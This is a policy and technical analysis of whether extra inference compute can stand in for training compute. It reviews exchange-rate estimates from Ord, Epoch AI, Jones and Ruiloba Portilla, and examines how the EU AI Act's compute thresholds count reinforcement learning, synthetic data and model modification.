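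Inference doesn't have to account for most of the operations in reinforcement learning. Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of active parameters, and training on it takes about 6N. A developer that trained on every token it generated would spend a quarter of its operations on generation, and one that discarded two-thirds of the attempts would spend half. Generation can take a larger share of chip time, because a model writes its tokens one after another, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach between 15 and 35 percent of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning, because so much of the work is inference. If generation ran at 5 percent of peak and the weight updates at 30 percent, generation would take two-thirds of the chip time even if the developer trained on every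 token.

The returns on this work were at first very large. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained base model. Over 8,000 training steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 10 to 71 percent. According to Epoch AI, in its joint post with Google DeepMind's newsletter, this training used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model.

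The same post compares OpenAI's o1, at a high inference setting, with GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 scored 77 percent and GPT-4o scored 48 percent. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, they scored 95 and 50 percent. Epoch believes that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o with additional compute equal to less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would have changed almost nothing. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that o1 was built from GPT-4o. As with the AIME scores, the gap between the models reflects both better training and longer answers.

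xAI pushed reinforcement learning much harder with Grok 4. A chart in its launch video suggested that the company had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord estimates the post-training compute at about 10²⁶ FLOP and says that performance doesn't seem to have improved significantly, though he calls this evidence inconclusive. The compute figure is also rough, since half of Epoch's total for Grok 4 would be 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

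Sparse feedback is a plausible reason for weak returns at that scale. Pre-training corrects the model at every token, whereas a reinforcement learning attempt many thousands of tokens long may be marked only once, as right or wrong. Ord has estimated that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information from each operation as pre-training does.

### Better models or longer answers?

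Reinforcement learning may help mainly by making a model better at each step, which takes no extra compute when the model is used, or by teaching it to make use of very long answers, which takes extra compute for every question. To separate the two effects, Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the older Sonnet. He attributed the newer model's gains at the older one's answer length to reinforcement learning, and the rest to longer answers.

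| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data and attributed about half of the gain to training. They credited training with all of Sonnet 3.7's improvement over the older model when its thinking mode was off. But even with thinking off, Sonnet 3.7's answers were about twice as long as the older model's, so some of that improvement came from length. Ord's method corrects for this. A weaker part of his analysis is the straight trend line he fitted to Sonnet 3.7's scores, because scores can't go above 100 percent and the true curve must bend. When he also tried curved lines, longer answers still accounted for most of the gain.

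The shares are a better guide to whether the added compute goes to training or use than to what caused the gain. Sonnet 3.7 could make good use of longer reasoning chains because it had been trained to do so with reinforcement learning. Without that training, it would probably have lost most of the 28 points in the first row as well as the six.

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by Ord, uses two OpenAI charts to compare how o1's accuracy on the AIME improves with reinforcement learning and with inference. Over about a hundredfold increase in compute, accuracy rose from roughly 33 to 66 percent with more training and from roughly 20 to 80 percent with more inference. Each tenfold increase therefore added about 16 points in training and 30 in inference. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent through training alone would take between three and four tenfold increases. Ord rounds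 this to 10,000 times the training compute, for a gain that 100 times the inference compute would also give. A later OpenAI chart, covering o1 and then o3, fits the training rate well, with accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 percent over four tenfold increases.

Poor returns hardly mattered while reinforcement learning used little compute. If it takes 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, multiplying it by ten raises total training compute by only 9 percent. Once it takes as much as pre-training, as it apparently did with Grok 4, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025 Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to that point. He expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability from reinforcement learning, and after that mostly gains that require longer answers, which users would have to pay for.

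Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that this rests on very few data points. Ord did find a later version of the o1 charts with numbers on the compute axis, which confirms the hundredfold range. Epoch's stronger objection is that the slope depends on the training method. In one study of reinforcement learning, performance improved more than twice as fast with compute under a newer method as under GRPO, an established one. That study used far less compute than o1 or o3, so its result may not carry over to them. But doubling the slope would be enough to bring reinforcement learning level with inference on Ord's charts, and OpenAI had little reason to look for efficient methods when the whole stage cost so little.

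The number of tokens needed to reach a given result also falls over time. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27 percent of the problems on FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the price fell only about threefold, but Epoch puts the usual decline in the cost of a given capability at between five- and tenfold a year. It warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small, heavily distilled models that account for part of the decline. Even so, an ability that at first requires very long answers can apparently be trained into a model's weights within a year.

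Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that models improved in 2025 mostly by taking on larger tasks at about the same fraction of the human cost. He makes a partial exception for the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on much more inference spending relative to human cost. This is an informed guess, and the curves he uses to illustrate it are based on invented data.

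Ord's calculation is convincing for the first reasoning models but much less reliable as a forecast. Later models have reached the same scores with fewer tokens, and Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning has also let models solve some tasks that no amount of inference could solve before. A regulator should therefore expect training and inference to raise capability together, because reinforcement learning determines how much inference a model can use well.

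### Feeding inference back into training

The simplest way to use inference during training is to have a strong model write training text. Good text seems scarce. Court documents revealed that Meta trained on LibGen, a large collection of pirated books, because it couldn't reach GPT-4's level without it. Ord infers from this that quality is the bottleneck, since the internet still holds about 30 times as much unused text as OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-4. A reasoning model can write large numbers of proofs and programs, an automatic checker can reject the faulty ones, and the developer can add the best of the rest to the next model's pre-training data.

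Developers already do versions of this. Microsoft had GPT-4o write much of the training text for its small model phi-4, and Epoch AI estimates that the writing came to about 25 percent of phi-4's pre-training compute budget, which is unusually high. For Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot had models design whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. If developers go no further, Ord sees little new for regulators. Better data would let pre-training grow again, and training compute would keep tracking capability much as before.

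The loop becomes more powerful if a developer can repeat it. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification. The developer amplifies a model by giving it a lot of inference compute, then distils the result by training a model to produce equally good answers without the extra compute. The new model is a better starting point, so amplifying it gives even better results, which the developer can distil in turn.

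DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero is the standard example, and Ord describes how it worked. It began as a neural network with random weights. Given a board position, the network suggested promising moves and estimated who would win. During training it played against itself with the help of a search program, which called the network thousands of times before each move to explore how the game might continue. The search chose better moves than the network would have chosen alone. After 25,000 games, DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's moves and the games' winners. The improved network then guided the search for the next 25,000 games.

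After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. After 40 days and 29 million games, which Ord calculates as about 1,160 rounds of the loop, it reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and the low 3,000s for the best human players. A 400-point Elo lead means about ten wins for every loss.

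Without any search, the final network still had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a professional, so training had put a great deal of skill into weights that began with none. Yet even at the end, search added more than 2,000 points. Distillation never made the network alone as strong as the network with search, so the strongest play still required extra inference compute at every move.

Go suits the method unusually well because its rules always determine who has won. Using the method on a language model requires a comparable test of whether the amplified answers are better. Mathematics and programming often provide one. Elsewhere, extra compute may produce little worth distilling. When Brown and colleagues had a small model make 10,000 attempts at maths questions instead of 100, with no checker to pick out the right answers, its accuracy rose by less than a percentage point. Ord lists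 other ways the loop could fail with language models. It might level off after a few rounds, need a larger model each time, or take years of engineering.

Companies do run single rounds of something similar. Reports suggest that OpenAI used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3, and companies routinely train small models on the reasoning of larger ones. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is also closely related, since the model makes many attempts and then learns to produce the successful ones more often. But in October 2025 Ord wrote that no company was known to have used the full loop successfully on a language model, and took that as a reason for caution.

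Ruiloba Portilla, writing in August 2026, looked for indirect signs. The loop needs cheap inference, and he found that the cost of running a standard group of benchmarks at a given score fell at a median rate of 73-fold a year. The estimate depends heavily on the method. Weighting the trends by how precisely he could measure them gave 32,000-fold, which dropped to 27-fold when he left out one group distorted by the very expensive o1. Models have also been shrinking by about 40 percent a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute, which makes it cheaper to generate training data with them. He concludes that the preconditions are in place but that his data cannot show whether any company is running the loop. Companies would want small, cheap models anyway, to serve their customers.

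### Agents that do the research

Developers also use their models as researchers, and this work doesn't fit well into either of Ord's categories. An agent that speeds up training software or runs an experiment isn't serving a customer, and its output need not become training data. It can still improve the next model by finding a way to get more capability from each operation. A count of the operations in a training run would not include that contribution, and companies would presumably record the work as research in their accounts.

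In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, as the company's core business plan. On his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed at this.

The best public figures on how fast this use is growing concern OpenAI. In an October 2026 analysis, part of Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Yafah Edelman and Luke Emberson found that spending on coding agents by researchers at OpenAI had recently been doubling about every month. Twelve doublings would multiply spending by 4,096, so the pace can't last long. Edelman and Emberson valued the usage at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which differ from what the computing costs the company. Their figures measure how much the researchers use agents, not how much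 this speeds up their research.

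## How much training compute can inference compute replace?

Suppose two models get the same score on a test. The first had ten times as much training compute as the second, and the second makes up for it by computing longer on each question. The exchange rate between the two kinds of compute is the number of orders of magnitude of extra inference that replace one order of magnitude of training at equal performance:

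exchange rate = log₁₀(factor by which inference rises) ÷ log₁₀(factor by which training falls)

Replacing a tenfold increase in training compute takes ten times the inference compute at a rate of 1 and a hundred times at a rate of 2, so a higher rate makes inference a worse substitute.

The rate at which inference compute replaces training compute compares multiples of each, rather than absolute amounts. Even 100 times the usual inference for one question is tiny next to the compute used in a training run. Any given rate also holds only over a limited range. The range matters more to a regulator because it determines how much extra inference can improve a lightly trained model, while the rate only determines how much inference that improvement takes.

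### Estimates from before reasoning models

Jones (2021) made the first careful measurement in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, using Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, an algorithm closely related to AlphaGo Zero. The networks chose their moves by searching through possible continuations. Jones saved snapshots of them at different stages of training, then had the snapshots play on a nine-by-nine board with searches of between 1 and 512 positions. With ten times as much training compute, a player could play equally well using about one-fifteenth of the search compute. Fifteen is about 10 to the power 1.18, so the exchange rate was 1.18.

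Jones had assumed that far less compute was needed during play than in training, and was surprised that compute in one could so easily replace compute in the other. His explanation was that a search has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve the network's play in every position it might meet. The trade was limited in both directions, because the search could not be reduced further once a network played well while searching only one position, and larger searches eventually stopped helping any given network.

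In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI collected similar estimates for several techniques. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces them. The table shows the largest trade each technique allows, in orders of magnitude. The last column gives the average rate, which is the inference figure divided by the training figure.

| Technique | Training | Inference | Exchange rate |
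|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining a smaller model | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Look-ahead search in games | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Pruning (deleting weights from a model) | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Repeated attempts, costly to check | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |

Villalobos and Atkinson drew these trades as curves of equal capability, with training compute on one axis and inference compute on the other. Each curve is L-shaped, and near the bend a developer can trade one kind of compute for the other. Along one arm, extra inference no longer makes up for any loss of training, and along the other, extra training no longer reduces the inference needed. Their rule of thumb was that each technique could save about one order of magnitude of either kind of compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other.

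Repeated attempts with a check that takes little compute have the worst rate in the table, but they can replace far more training compute than the other methods. If a program can recognise the right answer, a million times the inference compute can replace a thousand times the training compute. This makes the last row the most important one for compute thresholds.

Overtraining offers the best exchange rate between training and inference compute, and developers now do a great deal of it. In 2023, most still used as little training compute as they could for the performance they wanted. A developer who wanted to get under a threshold today could train a larger model on less text, which might cut training compute by up to 1.2 orders of magnitude while raising inference compute by only 0.7. But developers usually have a commercial incentive to overtrain. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining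 Compute-Optimal* (2026) combines the Chinchilla scaling law with a model of repeated attempts, and recommends small, heavily overtrained models across eight tasks when the compute budget includes those attempts. A small model can make many more attempts for the same compute.

Villalobos and Atkinson could not quantify the tradeoff for chains of thought, which have since become the main way of using more inference. Later work allows a rough figure. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that on GPQA, MATH and a mock version of the AIME, reasoning models did as well as ordinary models of similar scale trained with ten times the compute. Ord found that Anthropic's first reasoning model used chains about 30 times as long as its predecessor's. If the longer chains produced the whole gain, replacing one order of magnitude of training compute would take about 1.5 orders of magnitude of inference compute.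 Reinforcement learning produced some of the gain, so the chains alone must require more.

### Ruiloba Portilla's measurements

Ruiloba Portilla tested whether the old rule of thumb holds for reasoning models. He did the work during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement based on training-compute thresholds. He matched Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which also records how many tokens a model generates in each test run. The main analysis covers GPQA Diamond, the 2025 AIME, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents.

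For each test, he sorted the runs into eight bands by the number of tokens used, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He then repeated this within groups of models with similar training compute, each group covering half an order of magnitude between 10²² and 10²⁷ FLOP. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget, and the best scores required both a lot of training compute and many tokens.

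To get an exchange rate, he compared how many tokens each group needed to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla mistakenly gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude. The ratio is 14.4, which is 1.16 orders. Rounding can't explain the error, because a difference of 1.4 orders would mean the less heavily trained models needed 2.8 million tokens. The corrected rate of 1.16 is almost the same as the one Jones found for Hex. The long-document test gave a similar result, with models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needing about ten times as many tokens as models in the next range up.

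The second decimal place means little, because each group spans half an order of magnitude of training compute. If the two labels mark the lower edges of their groups, the training compute of a model in one group could differ from that of a model in the other by anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. That alone would allow rates from about 0.8 to 2.3.

Counting tokens also makes inference look like a worse substitute than it is, because each token from a larger model takes more compute. Under the Chinchilla recipe, a model trained with ten times the compute has about 3.2 times the parameters. The smaller model's 14.4 times as many tokens would therefore take only about 4.5 times the compute, for a rate of 0.66. Few developers follow that recipe now. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times the training compute of gpt-oss-20b but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters. With that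 size ratio, the rate would be about 1. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that tokens are an imprecise measure when models have different designs.

### What else differs between the models

Models trained with more compute are often newer, and newer models also tend to have better data and post-training. These improvements probably explain some of the gap between the groups. If so, the extra tokens made up for more than a tenfold difference in training compute, and replacing training compute alone would take fewer extra tokens than the rate of 1.16 implies. Averaging the ten best scores reduces this problem, since the best models in every group are likely to be recent, but it doesn't remove it.

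A second difficulty is that Epoch AI inferred the training compute of some closed models from their benchmark scores. If the data includes any of these models, the finding that more training compute goes with higher scores is partly circular.

The choice of tests biases the estimate in the other direction. Ruiloba Portilla had enough public runs only for a narrow group of tests, mostly in science, mathematics and other subjects with definite answers. Longer reasoning helps most in those subjects, so the rate is probably worse for tasks such as replying to a patient.

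He also left out repeated attempts, which he says deserve further study, and the omission could matter a great deal. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, a larger token budget barely helped on SWE-Bench Pro, but letting a model submit more than once added 14.4 percentage points, though a user gets the full benefit only with a reliable way to pick the right submission. Epoch AI also noted that Ord's estimates mostly cover longer reasoning and so may understate the returns to inference.

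### Two models with the same release date

Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of the two gpt-oss models avoids the problem of age, because OpenAI released them together. Both have low and high reasoning-effort settings. For each test, he divided the rise in score between the two settings by the rise in tokens, measured in orders of magnitude, and compared the two models' results.

The larger model scored higher on every test, but the benefit of extra tokens varied widely. On SciCode, a set of programming problems from scientific research, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much from each tenfold increase in tokens as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage was generally greatest on the harder tests.

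With a ratio of 5.15, the smaller model needs far more tokens to catch up. If ten times the tokens raised the larger model's score by 10 points, they would raise the smaller model's by about 2. At that rate, the smaller model would need more than 100,000 times the tokens to gain 10 points. But each slope is based on only two settings, and the ratio becomes very large when the lower slope is close to zero. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size, and it fits Snell and colleagues' finding that extra inference did little for a small model on the hardest questions.

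Inference is a good substitute for training on tasks that the smaller model can already do some of the time. On tasks it can't do at all, no single exchange rate describes the relationship between the two. Ruiloba Portilla concludes instead that inference replaces training most effectively on harder, longer tasks, because larger models gain more from each token there. But his own figures support the opposite conclusion, because when the more heavily trained model gains more from extra inference, inference adds to the value of training and can't easily replace it.

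### Where the curves flatten

Ruiloba Portilla also grouped the models by half-year of release to see whether the limits on inference were disappearing. Later groups scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most tests they could use more tokens before reaching their best score. But in every period, scores leveled off as tokens increased. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend, and in most periods the run with the most tokens did not have the highest score.

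These curves are weak evidence of a ceiling on what any particular model can do. Each one joins the best scores of different models, so a band with a high token count may contain some models that use many tokens but reason badly. Test scores also can't exceed 100 percent, so the best models' curves have to flatten. Finding a real ceiling requires giving the same model more and more compute.

McFadyen and colleagues did follow individual models as their budgets grew. They counted a curve as flat if, when the budget ran out, it was rising by less than 1 percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. The table shows how many models were still improving at that point.

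| Test | Largest token budget | Models still improving |
|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 6 of 6 |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | 50 million | 10 of 10 |
| AISI's simulated corporate network | 100 million | 3 of 5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no feedback | 5 million | 1 of 6 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 10 million | 0 of 6 |

Humanity's Last Exam is the only test here that Ruiloba Portilla also used, and most curves flatten on it in both analyses. His conclusion that returns run out in every period is therefore reasonable for exam questions, but it doesn't apply to agents that can run commands and see the results. AISI reports that about 8 percent of its narrow cyber tasks were solved only by agents with 10 million tokens or more. Two models levelled off on the corporate network, the oldest (Claude Sonnet 4.5) probably because it lacked the necessary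 ability, and the newest (Mythos Preview) probably because it had already completed most of the steps.

Some tasks stay out of a model's reach however large its inference budget. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within reach if the model solved it in at least two runs. Later models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this part of the study, and the extra tasks tended to be hard. If an older model fails a task at every budget tried, no amount of inference compute is known to make up for what it lacks. Later models aren't always trained with more compute (GPT-5 is an example), so better methods may account for some of the added reach.

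### Can inference lift a 10²⁴ model to the level of 10²⁷?

In his Forethought essay of February 2025, Ord described how inference could make the thresholds ineffective. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might get 10,000 times the usual inference compute and perform like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. It would have used a tenth of the training compute that triggers the EU's presumption of systemic risk, but would have the abilities of a model trained with ten times the threshold in the 2023 US order.

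The example replaces three orders of magnitude of training compute with four of inference compute, a rate of 1.33 orders of inference per order of training. The table shows what 10,000 times the inference would achieve at each published rate, and how much inference it would take to reach 10²⁷. It assumes that each rate holds over the whole range.

| Source of the rate | Rate | Level reached with 10,000 times the inference (FLOP) | Inference needed to reach 10²⁷ |
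|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiloba Portilla, corrected | 1.16 | 2.8 × 10²⁷ | 3,000 times |
| Jones, for Hex | 1.18 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 3,400 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as published | 1.4 | 7.2 × 10²⁶ | 16,000 times |
| Forethought essay | 1.43 | 6.3 × 10²⁶ | 19,000 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, costly checks | 1.45 | 5.7 × 10²⁶ | 22,000 times |
| Ord, October 2025 | 1.5 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 32,000 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, cheap checks | 2.0 | 10²⁶ | 1 million times |

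The Forethought essay treats each order of magnitude of inference as worth 0.7 orders of pre-training. Four orders of inference are then worth 2.8 orders of pre-training, slightly less than the three in Ord's example. His later figure of 1.5 orders of inference per order of training comes from his reading of Jones and Epoch AI, in which 1,000 times the inference matches 100 times the training. That is too pessimistic for Jones, where 15 times the inference matches 10 times the training, so 100 times the training takes only 225 times the inference.

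Every rate in the table takes the model to at least 10²⁶, so none of them undermines the example. Ruiloba Portilla thought his results slightly weakened the example, partly because of the 1.4 rate. But with the arithmetic corrected, his rate favours inference more than the one Ord assumed. Only his other reason, that extra tokens eventually stop helping, weakens the example.

Villalobos and Atkinson's ranges suggest limits on how much training compute inference can replace. If answers are hard to check, repeated attempts replace at most one order of magnitude, which brings the model to 10²⁵. Look-ahead search, where it works at all, would bring it to about 4 × 10²⁵. Villalobos and Atkinson thought combining techniques might save two or three orders in all, but techniques often overlap, so their ranges can't simply be added. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* also describes the trade as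 working over a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude. Only repeated attempts with answers that are easy to check reach 10²⁷ by themselves, and they take a million times the inference. Ruiloba Portilla's rate comes from a 14-fold difference in tokens, so applying it to a 10,000-fold increase is a long extrapolation.

Ord recognises that plateaus are the main obstacle. He thinks that giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the inference compute might waste most of it, but that companies are quickly finding ways to use more. His evidence is that OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. Those are separate models with different training, so the comparison doesn't show that a single model can make use of a 10,000-fold increase. ARC Prize tested the o3 preview at two settings that differed in compute by only about 170-fold.

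The starting point of the 10,000-fold increase also matters. A chatbot that normally answers in 500 tokens would go to 5 million, which is a routine budget for an agent today. A reasoning model that already uses 10,000 tokens would go to 100 million, the most that AISI has given any model on its simulated network. The largest budget AISI mentions is a billion tokens, which a recent model used on an Epoch AI test of rebuilding existing programs from scratch. Reasoning models have already used part of the range available when Ord wrote, and how much is left depends on the task.

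The example is realistic if the smaller model solves the problem once in many thousands of attempts and its answers can be checked easily and reliably. Someone breaking into a computer network may well have such a problem. For most other work, the evidence suggests that inference compute can substitute for a tenfold increase in training compute, perhaps a hundredfold one. Even a tenfold increase would take a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to the equivalent of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

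### A handful of answers or a billion

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how many answers someone needs. Suppose the developer of Ord's 10²⁴ model followed the Chinchilla recipe. The model would have about 91 billion parameters and need about 1.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If an ordinary answer is 1,000 tokens long, 10,000 times the inference means 10 million tokens:

1.8 × 10¹¹ × 10 million = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per answer

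A thousand such answers would take less than 0.2 percent of the compute that went into training the model. Training a 10²⁷ model instead would only save compute after about 550 million answers. A spy agency or a criminal group with a few important questions will never get near that number, but a company with a billion users could pass it in a day. (The sum leaves out the extra work of reading long contexts, which would bring the break-even point down.)

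Users can also choose which tasks get extra inference compute. Ord points out that someone can use 1,000 times the normal inference on a deep mathematical problem and the normal amount on everything else, whereas a larger training run makes the whole model more expensive. He expects the threat to thresholds to come at first from very large multiples of normal inference used on a few important tasks.

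A company with many customers has the opposite incentive. In an example from Epoch AI, a developer uses 1 unit of compute to train a model and 100 to run it for all its users. At an exchange rate of 1, the developer could train with ten times the compute and serve answers of the same quality with a tenth of the inference compute, which would cut the total from 101 units to 20. Epoch AI derives the general rule that total compute is lowest when training compute equals the exchange rate multiplied by all the inference compute used over the model's life. At the corrected rate of 1.16, about 54 percent of the compute should go to training.

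For someone with a single hard question, the same rule favours the least training and the most inference. The cheapest option is to download a model someone else has trained and spend the whole budget on running it.

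## What exactly do the thresholds count?

Running a downloaded model for 10,000 times as long as usual adds nothing to its training compute, so no compute threshold would count the extra computation. Laws differ more on whether to count what a developer does before release, such as using one model to write training data for another, spending months on reinforcement learning, or keeping the finished model for its own staff.

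### The European Union's two thresholds

The AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different kinds of task. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains how it interprets that chapter in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

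A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose 10²³ because training a model with about a billion parameters typically takes about that much compute. The threshold is only an indicator. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose. Providers, the companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

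The second threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, triggers a legal presumption that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Commission expects that standard to rise as models improve. A model with such capabilities counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider must test it (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the ordinary duties, but not from these.

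Providers have to estimate the total before the main pre-training run starts. If it will exceed 10²⁵, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. If not, they must keep tracking it, because later training can push the model over the threshold. The estimate may be off by 30 percent, so a provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith could have a true total of 1.04 × 10²⁵.

A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The guidelines set no token budget for those results, although some models score much higher with 10 million tokens than with 1 million. They advise providers to describe the tools the model is expected to use and how much text it can read at once, both of which affect how much it gains from extra inference. Providers cannot use safeguards as an argument, because a model that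 refuses dangerous requests still has the underlying capabilities, and the Commission wants the provider to keep managing the risk. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the model's size, data, training compute, benchmark results and reach in the EU market, according to *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Inference compute is not on the list, but an evaluation could reveal abilities that depend on it. Designation is therefore the EU's only existing way to cover a model that was trained with little compute but performs far better than that compute would suggest. The duties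 start when the Commission informs the provider, who can ask for a reassessment after six months.

### What goes into the EU's total

The Act's preamble counts compute used to improve a model "prior to deployment", and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Inference at deployment is therefore out. For everything earlier, the European Commission has a broad general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. (For the 10²³ threshold it counts only the compute that directly updates the weights.)

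The compute used to generate synthetic training data counts unless the data is publicly accessible. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the developer must count the compute for all 100. The exemption exists because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text.

The guidelines do not mention reinforcement learning by name, but its weight updates plainly count. The attempts a model makes during training are also text generated for training, so by the reasoning of the 100-sample example, the compute used to generate them should count too, including for failed attempts. Leaving it out would halve the figure for a developer that discards two-thirds of the attempts. The compute used to train a separate reward model does not count.

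Distillation gets lenient treatment. The provider must count the compute the teacher model uses to write non-public training text, but can leave out the compute that trained the teacher. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion active parameters, itself trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, writes a trillion tokens. A student with 20 billion parameters then trains on 20 trillion tokens, including those:

writing the data: 2 × 100 billion × 1 trillion = 2 × 10²³ FLOP

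training the student: 6 × 20 billion × 20 trillion = 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The student's official total is 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold. That total excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which was 77 times as much.

These rules also largely determine how the EU would treat iterated distillation and amplification. The inference compute used to produce better answers counts whenever the developer trains on those answers privately. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main pre-training run as work on the same model, so each further round on that model adds to the same total. A fresh pre-training run starts a new total, which would have to include the compute used to generate any synthetic data reused from earlier rounds, but not the compute used to train the models that generated it.

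It is harder to tell whether compute used for research counts. Providers need not count model evaluations, or experiments that help only "through lessons learnt by humans". That exclusion made sense when people ran the experiments. But if an AI agent finds a faster way to train and applies it, no human has to learn the lesson, and the text doesn't make clear whether the agent's compute counts.

### Changing someone else's model

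A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Epoch AI's estimate puts a third of gpt-oss-120b's training compute at about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The new provider's duties on documentation, copyright and training content cover only the modification.

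If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other model. A modifier who exceeds the limit for a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the duties that apply to providers of such models.

A modification can also push a smaller model over 10²⁵ FLOP, because the guidelines count the compute used to train any existing weights that a developer builds into a model. For gpt-oss-120b, crossing the threshold would take roughly another 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently large enough to meet the one-third test. Giving the model a bigger token budget involves no training, so it doesn't count towards the test, however much it improves the results.

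### The EU rules in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can also recall a model from the market and fine its provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If xAI was offering Grok 4 in the EU before August 2025, the model with the largest training run in Epoch AI's public estimates is still in that grace period.

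The threshold number has been in dispute since before the rules became enforceable. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require reopening the AI Act.

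*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies. The Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year and gave lower priority to the systemic-risk criteria (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April, the Commission had not committed to a change. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ within months.

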